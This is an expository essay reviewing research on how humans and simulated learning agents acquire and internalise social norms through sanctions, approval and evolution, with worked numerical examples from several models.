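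The results are strong evidence that people don't design sanctions for a learner that maximises payoffs. The message they meant to send is less clear. Fifteen participants in the first experiment rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the researchers expected. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto a path square, even one that led away from the house, which neither theory predicted. This group may have been trying to teach "stay on the path" before teaching the whole route. People may also be unprepared for a learner that repeats a loop to collect rewards, because real dogs get full, tired or bored and so rarely do this for long.

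These experiments also concern teachers, who can be wrong about how learners learn. *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* reports a similar expectation about punishment. People expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred it. They also expected a punishment to teach more when its meaning was easier to infer. In an earlier conference paper, *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues contrast this view with the usual approach of modelling punishment as a cost. But people's expectation that a harmless punishment would work doesn't show that it would deter someone who understood the message and didn't care.

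### What a learner can read into a scolding

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that learners have good reason to treat sanctions as messages. Their argument depends on the difference between reward and value. Honey is rewarding in itself, while walking to the shop has value only because it leads to honey. A teacher often knows more than the learner about where actions lead, so praise for setting off to the shop can tell the learner that the trip leads to something good. A learner who treats the praise as the reward learns only that setting off brings praise.

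A message can also apply to acts that the teacher never punished. Suppose a toddler climbs onto a chair to reach a shiny object on the kitchen counter, and his mother, who knows the object is a knife, scolds him for climbing the chair. If he asks himself why, he can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the object would also be bad, since all three acts belong to one plan. A child who merely linked the scolding with whatever was nearby might become wary of the refrigerator.

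The learner may go further and adopt the teacher's tastes. A father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys may want her to discover that sharing wins friends, or he may want her to enjoy sharing for its own sake, in which case she could keep wanting to share after he stops praising her.

This helps explain the dissident who expects prison for a pamphlet but feels no remorse, a case that Bain's theory could not easily explain. He understands what the government wants, but he doesn't accept it as a guide to what is worth wanting. If punishment is a message, its effect on conscience depends partly on whether the learner trusts the sender. Ho and colleagues suggest that children may have an inborn tendency to trust their parents, and that people may also copy the preferences of those who seem healthy or successful. Trust is therefore a large part of the explanation, but the theory explains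 much less about how trust develops than about what a trusting learner can infer.

There is little direct evidence about learners. To learn this way, people have to recognise which rewards and punishments are meant to teach them something, infer what the teacher values, and sometimes change what they themselves find rewarding. Ho and colleagues call the evidence for these abilities circumstantial, and much of it comes from studies of imitation. In one experiment, eighteen-month-olds who watched an adult try and fail to do something then did what the adult had been trying to do. In another, children watched an adult switch on a light with her head. They were more likely to copy her method if her hands had been free, presumably because she then seemed to have chosen it for a reason. Children who can infer the purpose of a movement may also be able to infer the purpose of a scolding, but these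 experiments didn't test that.

### Where a norm enters a decision

An incentive and a message may lead to the same conduct by changing different parts of a decision. Morris and Cushman use this idea to compare theories of why people comply with norms. In the reinforcement-learning framework, a decision depends on the options a person considers, the results they expect, the rewards they attach to those results, and the values they have stored from experience. Seemingly unrelated theories can then be sorted by which of these parts a norm changes.

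Ravi arrives late at a bus stop and sees a gap near the front of the queue. The table gives four reasons he might go to the back and, for each one, a change that would remove only that reason.

| What the norm changes | Why Ravi goes to the back | What would change his mind |
|---|---|---|
| Expected results | He thinks people will shout at him | Learning that nobody will object |
| Rewards | He would dislike having treated people unfairly | Ceasing to care about fairness |
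| Stored value | Pushing in has gone badly for him before | Pushing in repeatedly without trouble |
| Options considered | Pushing in doesn't occur to him | Somebody suggesting it |

Economic theories of punishment usually explain behaviour by the results people expect, theories in which people have a taste for fairness explain it by rewards, and Cushman's account of harm aversion explains it by stored values. A sanction that works as an incentive changes what Ravi expects to happen to him. One that works as a message could teach him what other people want, which might then change his expectations, his own tastes or both. He could therefore have a mixture of motives for queuing, and we can't tell what the mixture is just by seeing him queue.

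Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by making people decide quickly, which should increase their reliance on stored values. Morris and Cushman cite experiments in which people under time pressure cooperated more in money games. This could mean that complying with norms is a habit, or that people are kinder when they have no time to think. Hurried people were also quicker to retaliate against bad treatment, which fits compliance better than kindness. But Morris and Cushman point out that a good test would also vary whether the norm was present, which researchers had often not done. If compliance is a habit, hurry should have an effect only when the norm is present. In one experiment, researchers tried to teach some participants a norm of competition, but these participants' contributions differed from the other group's by only about one cent out of forty.

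Time pressure also proved a less reliable tool than it had seemed. A 2017 replication of one of the best-known experiments, run in 21 laboratories, found that time pressure had almost no effect on cooperation when the researchers included participants who had missed the time limit. The framework is still useful for identifying what would count as evidence for each theory, but it doesn't establish which variable matters most outside the laboratory.

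### Where approval gets its force

Praise can be an incentive only if people enjoy it. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes that people learn to enjoy it. Caregivers tend to provide food, warmth and touch when they are in a good mood, and may be loud and frightening when they are upset. A baby therefore learns to value signs of approval much as it learns to value the sight of a bottle, and eventually approval becomes rewarding in itself.

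Once it does, approval can pass on norms faster and with less harm than experience can. Someone who learns about poisonous mushrooms by eating one may die, while a child who is scolded for picking one suffers very little. A neighbour who knows better can object to a farmer's bad technique immediately. Without that objection, the farmer may have to wait a year for the crop to fail, and even then can't be sure whether to blame the technique, the seed or the weather.

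The argument depends on the neighbour wanting the farmer to succeed. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that interests were aligned well enough in early human groups that hunted together, perhaps as early as 1.8 million years ago. In this account, everyone could see who took too much meat, and parents gained from teaching their children to share because a greedy child might lose a place in the hunt. The paper explains how norms could have begun to spread, but offers no direct evidence that they spread this way. It also defines a norm only as a regularity in behaviour, which reinforcement can produce more easily than a standard people feel bound by.

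*Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) likewise begins with ordinary learning. Heyes argues that infants inherit general learning abilities and a heightened sensitivity to social rewards, rather than a mental system that evolved specifically for acquiring and enforcing rules. A child who gets a hug for giving someone a toy learns to give by the same process that teaches her to reach for toys. Several experiments support a role for general mechanisms. For example, when adults rate faces or music and then discover that other people disagree, brain areas that also process punishment respond.

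Heyes separates this early learning from explicit thought about norms, which develops gradually through conversation and other contact with people. A child at first shares because people smile when she does. Later she realises that they smile because they expected her to share. In the terms used here, she first treats a smile as a payoff and later understands it as a message. Children then start to comment on what people ought to do, as well as complying with norms and enforcing them. One study found that 10- to 15-year-olds reasoned better about moral dilemmas if their parents and friends asked for their opinions and checked that they had understood the answers. This is a correlation, and parents may ask more questions of children who already reason well.

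Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, instead proposes that approval is rewarding from birth, through a mechanism he calls "approval reward". A person feels pleasure when friends or people they admire think well of them, and displeasure when those people think badly of them. Imagining these reactions has a similar but weaker effect, so someone can feel proud of new jeans before anybody has seen them. Byrnes thinks this explains why people seek credit, avoid blame and follow norms, and why they are selective about whose norms they follow, as when a 13-year-old copies 17-year-olds but ignores the opinions of 40-year-olds.

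The brain circuit behind this is hypothetical. The selectivity also fits the idea that people learn to enjoy approval, since teenagers have more to gain from the respect of slightly older teenagers. Early neglect might provide a better test. If children learn to enjoy approval because it comes with care, those whose caregivers smiled but gave little comfort should value smiles less. But neglect affects so much else in a child's development that this result would be hard to interpret.

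A critic of Byrnes's hypothesis objected that it explains why people follow norms but not why they enforce them. If Carol's friends admire honesty, she can win their approval by being honest. She can also win it by criticising a liar, but only if her friends already take such criticism as a sign that she values honesty. In a society where nobody had ever punished a liar, they would have no reason to take it as a sign of that, so she would have no reason to expect their approval.

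Byrnes replied that people get angry with one another for reasons unrelated to norms. If two sisters want different dinners and their parents can choose only one, each sister is an obstacle to the other. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry about things they dislike. Carol can then show that she dislikes lying by getting angry at a liar. The hypothesis is then more complete, but it depends on anger to start enforcement, and Byrnes says he has not worked out in detail how one person comes to see another as an enemy.

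Heyes starts from a simpler idea, that people and other animals tend to like what is familiar and dislike the unexpected. A child who sees someone break with custom may therefore feel bad and react in an unfriendly way, without meaning to teach a lesson. The reaction still punishes the unusual behaviour. This could explain why children aged 18 months to three years protest when a puppet uses an object differently from an adult they have just watched. Heyes suggests testing the explanation by rewarding children for doing the opposite of what adults do. If their protests come from ordinary learning, they should then object when the puppet copies the adult.

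Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because people also condemn common behaviour, such as lying to avoid embarrassment. Heyes allows for this by giving explicit rules a growing role as children get older. Westra and Andrews go further in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* and argue that many different mechanisms support norms. If they are right, we shouldn't expect one theory of approval to explain both why Carol tells the truth and why she criticises people who don't.

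### Agents that learn from one another's punishments

Computer simulations can show whether a proposed set of motives is enough to produce norms. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) presents agents that learn what their group disapproves of by observing whom it punishes. In one game, agents eat berries and can replant bushes in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone does better if the group settles on one. All the agents would rather eat than plant. Half get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and half get twice as much from green.

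Agents can punish one another with a beam. One hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the agent for 25 steps and deducts 10 points. An agent takes the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can often see who has been planting and who has been free-riding.

Every agent has a classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability that the group would punish the agent shown in a scene. The classifier trains on every occasion when one agent could have hit another, whether or not it did. Agents also get a bonus for punishing when this probability is at least 50 percent, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for punishing when it is lower. They get neither for not punishing.

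Groups of these agents were more likely than ordinary reinforcement learners to settle on one colour, and they collected more reward even after subtracting what they gave up to punish others. They didn't punish less overall, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished. They also did better in a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, although they punished more.

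The simulation shows that a sanction can be both an incentive and a source of information. The beam is a penalty that agents try to avoid, and it also shows the rest of the group what others disapprove of. When Vinitsky and colleagues let agents learn only from punishments they had seen, the groups still did better than ordinary learners but not as well as those with access to every punishment. In human groups, gossip may similarly let people learn from punishments they didn't witness.

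The agents also learned pointless norms. Some groups settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred, because early on they happened to plant blue and punish agents that didn't. The classifier learned the pattern and the agents then enforced it. Bain's examples of honour codes and washing customs suggested that punishment can make people care about almost anything, and here punishment had the same effect with nobody in authority.

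In the cleaning game, when the researchers let the classifier keep learning throughout, the group's reward rose quickly and then collapsed. They aren't certain why, but the classifier may have forgotten how to recognise misbehaviour once agents stopped misbehaving and it no longer saw examples. To prevent this, the researchers normally stopped the classifier from learning after a fixed period. A lack of new experience preserves the aversion of the child who avoids shouting, but it may have caused these agents to lose a norm, because a neural network can overwrite what it learned earlier when its training no longer includes it.

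The simulation does not answer the critic's question about enforcement, because Vinitsky and colleagues gave the agents a motive to join the group in punishing. They also specified which events count as sanctions, so an agent that hits a rival to take a berry counts as expressing disapproval. People have to work out whether someone means to correct them or just wants the berry, and Ho and colleagues consider that inference essential to learning from sanctions.

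### Hitting when no rule forbids it

These agents treat planting the wrong colour and living off others' work as the same kind of offence, because the group punishes both. Young children seem to distinguish moral offences from breaches of convention, which the agents can't do. From the 1970s onwards, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children whether acts such as hitting or talking at nap time would be all right if there were no rule against them, or if the teacher allowed them. Children as young as three or four tended to say that talking would be all right but hitting would still be wrong.

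Religious children made a similar distinction about divine commands. Larry Nucci and Turiel found that many Christian and Jewish children thought it would be acceptable to work on the holy day if God had made no rule about it, but that stealing or hitting would still be wrong. If children thought acts were wrong only because they had been punished for them, removing the rule should make both kinds of act acceptable. Adults scold children for both, sometimes equally harshly, so the severity of the scolding probably doesn't explain the difference.

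Defenders of learning theories can reply that hitting has bad results besides a scolding. The victim usually cries, whatever the school rules are. Suppose the child who hits values the victim's distress at −6 and the scolding at −4, while talking at nap time upsets nobody and brings a scolding worth −10.

| Act | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting | −6 − 4 = −10 | −6 |
| Talking at nap time | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |

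A child who keeps track of each act's separate results, as Fornari and colleagues' participants did, will see why removing the rule matters to one act and not the other. A child who stores only a total for each act won't, because the two acts will have the same value. The findings therefore count against the idea that conscience is a record of past scoldings, but not against learning from the consequences of one's acts. Turiel thought that children work out moral rules partly by seeing what hitting does to people.

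If this reply is right, people unmoved by distress should draw the distinction poorly. James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopathic offenders drew it poorly, but in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave offenders a different version of the test and found that overall psychopathy scores didn't predict performance. The reply also explains why people expect an act to have a bad result more easily than it explains why they judge the act wrong. When a nurse's injection makes a child cry, children don't usually conclude that she has done wrong, so they must be considering her reasons as well as the tears.

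Treating sanctions as messages can help here. An adult who says "look, you've hurt her" gives a different reason from one who says "we don't talk at nap time", even if they sound equally cross. A child who wonders why the adult objected can infer that hitting would be wrong at home too. Heyes cites work by the philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues suggesting that people could learn to respond differently to moral and conventional offences through general-purpose processes. Their account assumes that learners already have concepts such as intention and cause, so it reduces the specifically moral knowledge children need at birth but doesn't eliminate it.

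Other critics doubt that the distinction is as sharp as Turiel's interviews suggest. In 2007, Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked adults about an officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many who condemned this on a modern ship thought it had been acceptable 300 years earlier, when it was common and legal, although the whipping would hurt just as much. Children can also be strict about harmless differences. In research that Heyes describes, children aged 4 to 13 learned that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music, and they disapproved of a member who preferred another. Some said that this wasn't allowed, although nobody had told them of a rule.

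## How a norm comes to bind when nobody is watching

Turiel asked children whether hitting would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. Adults face a similar question whenever they could break a norm undetected. Suppose Ines buys eggs at an unattended farm stall and puts money in the cash box. She has internalised the norm of paying if she follows it for its own sake, even when she expects no sanction. *How we learn social norms* adds that people who have internalised a norm keep following it when others don't, and react emotionally when somebody breaks it.

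Ines might also pay out of habit, because she fears that the farmer will catch her, or because she wants her neighbours to think well of her. For each case, the table lists a change that should make her stop paying.

| Why Ines pays | What should stop her |
|---|---|
| Fear of detection | Learning that the farmer never pursues anyone, although neighbours can see the stall |
| Concern for reputation | Shopping at a stall far from home, where nobody knows her |
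| Habit | Finding no cash box, only a notice asking customers to post the money |
| Internalised norm | None of these |

A distant stall would also remove most of the fear of detection, so researchers need the first change to tell fear from concern for reputation. Removing the cash box can reveal habit because a habit attaches to a familiar act. Someone who pays out of habit has a stored value for putting coins in a box, which gives her no reason to post a cheque. She might also keep dropping coins into a box that she knows the farmer has abandoned, which would be pointless for someone who cared about paying him.

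If Steven Byrnes is right that people enjoy merely imagining approval, a concern for reputation could keep Ines honest even far from home. People break even norms they have internalised when the temptation is strong enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* (Gintis, 2003) allows for mixed motives by defining an internal norm as one that people enforce partly through their own shame, guilt and loss of self-esteem.

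Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, put several of these motives into one equation, which *Modelling social norms* gives as:

u(x) = A₀π − ½A₁(x − y)² − ½A₂(x − ỹ)² − ½A₃(x − x̃)² − ½A₄(x − G)²

Here x is what a person does, u is how much they prefer doing it, and π is the material payoff. The person might depart from four standards: their own view of what is right (y), what they think others consider right (ỹ), what they expect others to do (x̃), and what an authority recommends (G). The weights A₀ to A₄ measure how much each part matters to them.

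Suppose Ines thinks £6 is the right price. She gives a weight of 1 to her money and to her own view, and no weight to anything else. She does best by paying £5, because saving another pound wouldn't be worth the discomfort. Her neighbour Tom has no view of his own but gives a weight of 1 to the disapproval of others, who he thinks expect £6. He also pays £5. At a distant stall where nobody will judge them, Tom pays nothing and Ines still pays £5.

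In this model, personal norms also drift towards what other people do, what the authority recommends and what the person already does. This last drift has the same form as the update rule, y ← y + α(x − y), with the person's own conduct in place of the reward. If Tom starts out thinking he owes nothing but keeps paying £5 because of the neighbours, an α of 0.1 raises his personal norm to £0.50 after one purchase and about £3.26 after ten. Gavrilets bases this on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. People who comply for show could therefore come to believe in the norm, provided they mind the inconsistency.

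### Why learned conduct should fade

Conduct that people learn from sanctions should disappear once the sanctions stop. A learned avoidance, such as the child's reluctance to shout, can last because a child who doesn't shout won't find out that the punishment has stopped. But someone who keeps doing what a norm requires will soon notice that the praise has ended.

Suppose parents praise a child for tidying up, and the praise minus the effort is worth 10. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a starting value of 0, tidying has a value of 8.75 after three times. The parents then stop noticing, so only the effort is left, worth −1. The value falls to 3.9 the next time, then to 1.4, 0.2 and −0.4. After four unpraised tidyings, the child should prefer to leave the room as it is. A child using model-based learning would stop sooner, on realising that no more praise was coming. Yet many adults keep tidying,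 paying what they owe and telling the truth decades after anyone last praised them for it.

### A learner that rewards itself

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, suggest that children learn to predict their caregivers' reactions and then use the predictions as rewards. They tested the idea on software agents. Each agent can turn on the spot or move forward on a grid of 25 squares, which contains a green square and three blocks in random positions. Every forward move subtracts 0.045 from its reward. When it reaches the green square, a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 and the layout changes.

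After 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each, the caregiver left. Agents that used a standard reinforcement-learning method soon stopped going to the green square. They had learned correctly, since walking now brought them only small losses.

Other agents had an additional neural network, the inner model. While the caregiver was present, they stored the rewards she gave and trained the network to predict them from the agent's situation and action. The agent's utility was:

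U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

U is the total reward the agent tries to maximise over time. Rₑ is the reward from the environment, here only the penalty for walking. Rₛ is the social reward from the caregiver, and Rᵢ is the reward the inner model predicts she would give. P is 1 when she is present and 0 when she is absent, so the agent receives either the real social reward or the predicted one. The final step onto the green square is worth −0.045 + 0.4 = 0.355 while she is present. After she leaves, it is worth −0.045 to an agent without an inner model, but still 0.355 to one with an accurate inner model.

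Agents with the inner model kept reaching the green square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed. They could also learn in places where she had never rewarded them. In one test, agents trained with a single block on the grid and then spent another 6,000 episodes on grids with five blocks, guided only by inner reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner scored them by the rewards the caregiver would have given in 100 new episodes. These agents did better than those that had stopped learning when she left, and not detectably worse than those that received her real rewards on the new grids. With only ten training runs of each kind, the test could have missed a small difference.

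The inner model transfers well because it only has to recognise that stepping onto the green square is good, which is easier than the agent's task of finding a whole route there. An agent that has this goal can work out a new route when blocks are in the way, just as Ines can post her money when the cash box is gone.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner also trained agents to help. A boulder blocked another player's path to the green square, and the learner could move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner only when the other player reached the square. When she left after 2,400 episodes, agents without the inner model stopped helping, while those with it continued to help in new layouts. If she had rewarded them for moving the boulder, they might have learned that moving boulders was the goal. These agents can't work out that moving the boulder was only a means of helping, though a child who treats praise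 as a message could.

The inner model can also mislead the agent. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the usual data, the agents' inner rewards rose after the caregiver left, but they reached the green square less often. Some went round in loops that the faulty model scored highly. In these simulations, more experience of the caregiver fixed the problem, because the model's error fell about tenfold each time the number of social rewards it learned from doubled. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the caregiver's effort and the delay to the learner's independence outweigh the improvement that further feedback would make to the inner model.

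Part of the main result follows from the agents' design. Their utility function includes inner reward, so an agent with an accurate inner model has the same incentives after the caregiver leaves as before. This shows that self-reward would solve the puzzle, but not that children solve it that way. The transfer to new layouts and the loops are more informative, since neither follows directly from the utility function.

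The agents are also less selective than people. They learn from whoever provides the rewards, so they would internalise a jailer's rules as readily as a parent's. To represent the dissident with his pamphlet, the model would need a way to select whose reactions are worth learning from.

It is also debatable whether predicting someone's approval counts as valuing an act for its own sake. A man who tidies because he can imagine his mother's disapproval may just be worried about his reputation with an imaginary audience. If he is thinking about what she would say now, we would expect him to stop once we told him she no longer cares about tidiness. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent would carry on, because its inner model learned from her past rewards. In this respect, it fits the definition of internalisation better than the man does.

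### New rewards from conditioning and imitation

Animals can acquire new rewards by a simpler process. In *On the origin of the reward function*, the psychologist Rigoli (2026) asks how people come to value new things for their own sake, rather than as means of getting what they already want. One way is conditioned reinforcement. A rat that repeatedly sees a signal just before food arrives will later press a lever to make the signal appear, even though no food follows.

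Parkinson and colleagues tested in 2005 whether rats press the lever for the signal only because they still expect food. They gave rats the food together with a chemical that made them ill, so that the rats no longer valued the food. The rats still pressed the lever for the signal, which had become an end in itself, as Bain thought money could.

If the same thing happens to the child who tidies up, the sight of a neat room, which used to come before praise, becomes rewarding in itself. Tidying then brings a reward every time, whether or not a parent notices, so its value need not fall below zero. The experiment with rats showed that the signal kept its value after the food had lost its own, but not that a learned reward can last for years without support.

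In Rigoli's other process, imitative incentive learning, a person adopts someone else's ends. A boy whose older sister takes pride in her handwriting may come to want good handwriting too, although nobody has praised him for it. Sanctions didn't produce this motive, so we have no reason to expect it to fade when they stop. Rigoli suggests that conditioned reinforcement evolved because it simplifies decisions, and that imitation evolved because it makes social learning more useful and cooperation easier.

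### Why a conscience could evolve

Someone who pays at the stall only when others are watching keeps more money than Ines, who always pays. If the extra money helps people raise children, evolution should favour the cheat. Gintis tried to explain why it might instead favour people like Ines, starting with norms that benefit those who follow them, such as keeping clean, working steadily and planning ahead.

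People could apparently follow these norms out of self-interest, without internalising them. Gintis replies that people aim at what they find rewarding, rather than at fitness (success in surviving and leaving descendants), and that their inborn rewards evolved to suit earlier environments. When human culture began to change quickly, those rewards no longer matched what helped people to survive. Genetic change would have been far too slow to fix this, but people who could take on new goals from others adapted much faster.

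In Gintis's model, one gene determines whether a person can internalise norms. This ability reduces fitness by a share u because it requires extra mental machinery. A useful norm raises fitness by a share t. Gintis then adds an altruistic norm, which benefits the group but lowers the fitness of the person who follows it by a share s. The table uses the values of t (0.3) and u (0.05) from his simulations, with s set at 0.05.

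| Person | Fitness before any benefit from others' altruism |
|---|---|
| Cannot internalise norms | 1 |
| Can internalise norms but has none | 0.95 |
| Has only the useful norm | 0.95 × 1.3 = 1.235 |
| Has both norms | 0.95 × 1.3 × 0.95 ≈ 1.173 |

People who internalise both a useful norm and an altruistic one do worse than people who internalise only the useful one, but better than those who can't internalise norms at all. Gintis took this idea from Herbert Simon, who had suggested that altruism could persist because people learn it through a general readiness to learn what their society teaches, and that readiness generally leaves them better off.

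The altruistic norm would still die out among people who have the gene if they learned it only from their parents. In the model, children with the gene are equally likely to take a norm from either parent, and schools, rituals and social pressure convert some of those who don't get the altruistic norm at home. Let γ be the share whom these outside influences would convert if everyone else held the norm, and let s be the proportion by which altruism reduces the number of children a person leaves. Altruism is stable if γ is greater than s. For example, if altruists leave 5 percent fewer children, a society that converts 30 percent of those without the norm more than makes up the loss.

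People also copy those who are better off, which works against altruism. Altruism remains stable only while k, the strength of this tendency, is below (γ − s) / (1 − γ). With γ at 0.3 and s, the altruist's loss, at 0.05, the limit is about 0.36. If s were 0.25, the limit would be 0.07, so even a weak tendency to copy better-off people could destroy altruism.

Internalisation is harder to get started. When the gene is rare, someone who has a single copy of it and the useful norm will usually have a partner with neither, and only a quarter of their children will inherit both. With the values in the table, the number of people with both would fall by about 38 percent each generation. Gintis lists several ways round this, including a norm that more than doubles fitness, parents who are especially good at passing the norm on, and people who tend to choose partners like themselves.

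Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, doubt that people would pick up altruism by mistake along with useful norms. Going to war or passing up a chance to steal obviously leaves a person worse off, so a sensible learner could refuse to copy it. Gintis had argued that people can't tell which norms will benefit them. Many believe, for example, that immorality causes disease just as poor hygiene does, and nobody can check more than a few of the beliefs they grow up with. Gintis's argument is convincing for honesty, which usually benefits the honest person, but less so for dying in battle.

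*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* gives an explanation that doesn't rely on mistakes. People who hunt together do better with partners who want to share the meat than with partners who share only when they have to. People with a conscience would therefore find partners more easily. But anyone can claim to have a conscience, so people would need evidence that is hard to fake. On this theory, reputation helps to explain why the motive to share evolved, even though someone who has it may share without thinking about reputation.

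### How strongly a norm should bind

In Gintis's model, a person either has a norm or doesn't. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, let people internalise norms to different degrees. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, build on their utility function, which for a norm of working for the group is:

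u = (1 − η)π + vηx

Here x is 1 if the person works and 0 if not, π is the material payoff, and v is the value of working under the norm. The trait η, which children inherit, runs from 0 to 1. A person with η = 0 is "undersocialised" and cares only about the payoff, while one with η = 1 is "oversocialised" and cares only about the norm.

Suppose working leaves a person worse off by L than not working. They will work if η is greater than L / (L + v). When v is 1, a loss of 0.75 requires an η above 0.43. If others punish people who don't work, so that the loss from working falls to 0.25, an η just over 0.2 is enough. A loss of 9 requires an η above 0.9, and someone with η = 1 will work whatever the loss.

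In the simulations, people start with almost no internalisation of norms and repeatedly decide whether to work for the group and whether to punish those who don't. People with higher material payoffs leave more offspring, and more productive groups are more likely to leave descendant groups. Half of each new generation then moves to another group. The satisfaction of following a norm affects what people do but does not itself help them reproduce.

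Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolved under a wide range of conditions, usually to an intermediate level. It evolved much more easily, and affected behaviour more, when groups promoted the punishment of free riders. Promoting only work for the group was not effective. Gintis had given one reason why punishment might be a less burdensome norm to internalise. If cooperating lowers a member's payoff by 0.4, 80 percent of the group are willing to punish and 5 percent shirk, each punisher has to inflict punishment worth only 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.8 = 0.025, because the threat is usually enough to deter shirking.

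Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, rebuilt the model and tested 121 combinations of the values a norm could assign to cooperation and punishment, running each 25 times for 30,000 generations. When the norm assigned value mainly to punishment, more than 80 percent of people cooperated, although the average person gave the norm a weight of only 0.2 to 0.4. When the norm assigned cooperation the maximum value of 1 and punishment a value of 0.5, only about 3 percent cooperated.

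The inequality suggests why praising cooperation can backfire. A higher v lets people with a low η cooperate, so those with slightly more conscience than the rest start making sacrifices while the others free-ride. They leave fewer offspring, and internalisation never gets established. People who internalise a norm of punishing also make a sacrifice, but their punishment makes cooperation worthwhile even for people with no conscience.

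Kido and Takezawa also let people internalise whatever most of their group was doing. This tendency to conform stayed very weak if it started near zero. When Kido and Takezawa assumed that people had already evolved some conformity for other purposes, it could also support cooperation, producing societies that depended more on conformity than on punishment.

### When half of all cheating goes unseen

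Punishment deters only those who think others may catch them. Odouard and colleagues asked whether internalisation could make up for this. In their simulations, agents can pay a cost c to produce a benefit for the group, and any agent that others see shirking loses its share of the benefit. Every agent knows the chance that others will see it, which varies at random between 0 and 1 from round to round, so about half of all actions go unseen. Apart from occasional errors, an agent cooperates when:

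p × b ≥ (1 − m) × c

Here p is the chance that others will see the agent, b is the share it stands to lose, and m is its willingness to cooperate regardless. If c is 1 and b is 2, an agent with m = 0 cooperates only when p is at least 0.5. An agent with m = 0.5 cooperates only when p is at least 0.25, and an agent with m = 1 always cooperates.

Internalisers gradually raise m towards 1 while most of their group cooperates, and lower it towards 0 while most of it doesn't. Other agents either keep the same m for life or change it in whichever direction gives them the highest payoff. Internalisers made up 2 percent of agents at the start. For comparison, the researchers ran the same simulations with unconditional cooperators in place of the internalisers.

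Internalisers never became a majority, and where they made the most difference they averaged only about 10 percent of the population. They had no clear effect when the benefits of cooperation were very low or very high relative to the cost. Between those extremes, they usually at least doubled cooperation beyond the 5 percent that occurred by error.

Most of the increase came from other agents. If internalisers raise the shared benefit from 2 to 2.5, shirkers have more to lose, so an agent that only calculates will now cooperate when the chance of detection is 0.4. Internalisers also helped sustain cooperation. In one version of the simulation, highly cooperative groups stayed that way 96 percent of the time if they had many internalisers and 76 percent of the time if they had few. In another version, which placed groups on a map, 3 percent of low-cooperation rounds belonged to slumps of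 more than 3,000 rounds, compared with 33 percent when there were no internalisers.

Internalisers pushed groups towards either very high or very low cooperation. Groups with more internalisers didn't cooperate more on average, because internalisers in an uncooperative group stop cooperating too. The researchers think cooperation still rose overall because the highly cooperative groups outcompeted the rest.

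These internalisers return to pure calculation when most of their group stops cooperating, whereas someone who has fully internalised a norm, as *How we learn social norms* describes, would keep following it. The simulations therefore show what a few people can achieve by conforming when nobody is watching, but not whether a few people with firm convictions could do the same.

### Who bears the cost

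In Odouard and colleagues' simulations, internalisers helped raise cooperation, but their numbers fell once it was high. They cooperated even when unseen, while others cheated, so they left fewer offspring. The agents around them kept the benefits of a cooperative group for some time after this decline.

Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations sometimes produced a few oversocialised individuals who would make extreme sacrifices for the group regardless of their material payoff. They may lose almost all of that payoff, but by their own utility function they lose nothing, because at η = 1 they no longer care about it. Neither payoff nor utility is the same as welfare, so the models can show who ends up with less but not how bad that is for them.

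Lozano and colleagues added rank to the model. After each round of group work, people fight over what it produced, and the higher-ranked person wins 90 percent of the time and takes the loser's share. People at the bottom expect to lose much of what they earn, so they give the payoff less weight when deciding whether to work. For someone four points below the middle of the scale, the payoff counts for about 12 percent of its full value, against 88 percent for someone four points above. The norm therefore binds low-ranked people at a lower η. If working means a loss of 0.75 and v is 1, the low-ranked person will work with an η of just over 0.08, while the high-ranked person needs an η of about 0.4.

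When there was no limit on differences in rank, about half the population worked and the higher-ranked half took much of what they produced. Those who worked did so because it was their only chance of getting anything, but there was little internalisation because the people most likely to benefit from it rarely reproduced. When Lozano and colleagues limited the differences in rank, internalisation rose considerably and much of the population cooperated. An observer who saw only the work might have wrongly concluded that internalisation was the same in both societies.

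Gintis points out that people who can internalise norms can also internalise ones that harm their group, as long as following them doesn't harm the individual too much. He expected competition between groups to remove such norms, and tested this in a simulation of 256 groups of 100 people. Each group had its own norm, which could lower or raise everyone's fitness by up to 1. After 100 rounds, no group with a harmful norm survived, and more than 85 percent of people followed norms that benefited their group.

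The result depends on how much the group norm could change fitness. Someone with only the useful norm has a fitness of 1.235, and a group norm that everyone follows could add or remove most of that, while following it reduced a person's fitness by at most 10 percent. Real customs that harm a group usually do less damage, so competition between groups would take longer to remove them. Gintis cites accounts of societies that kept very burdensome norms, such as those demanding displays of physical prowess.

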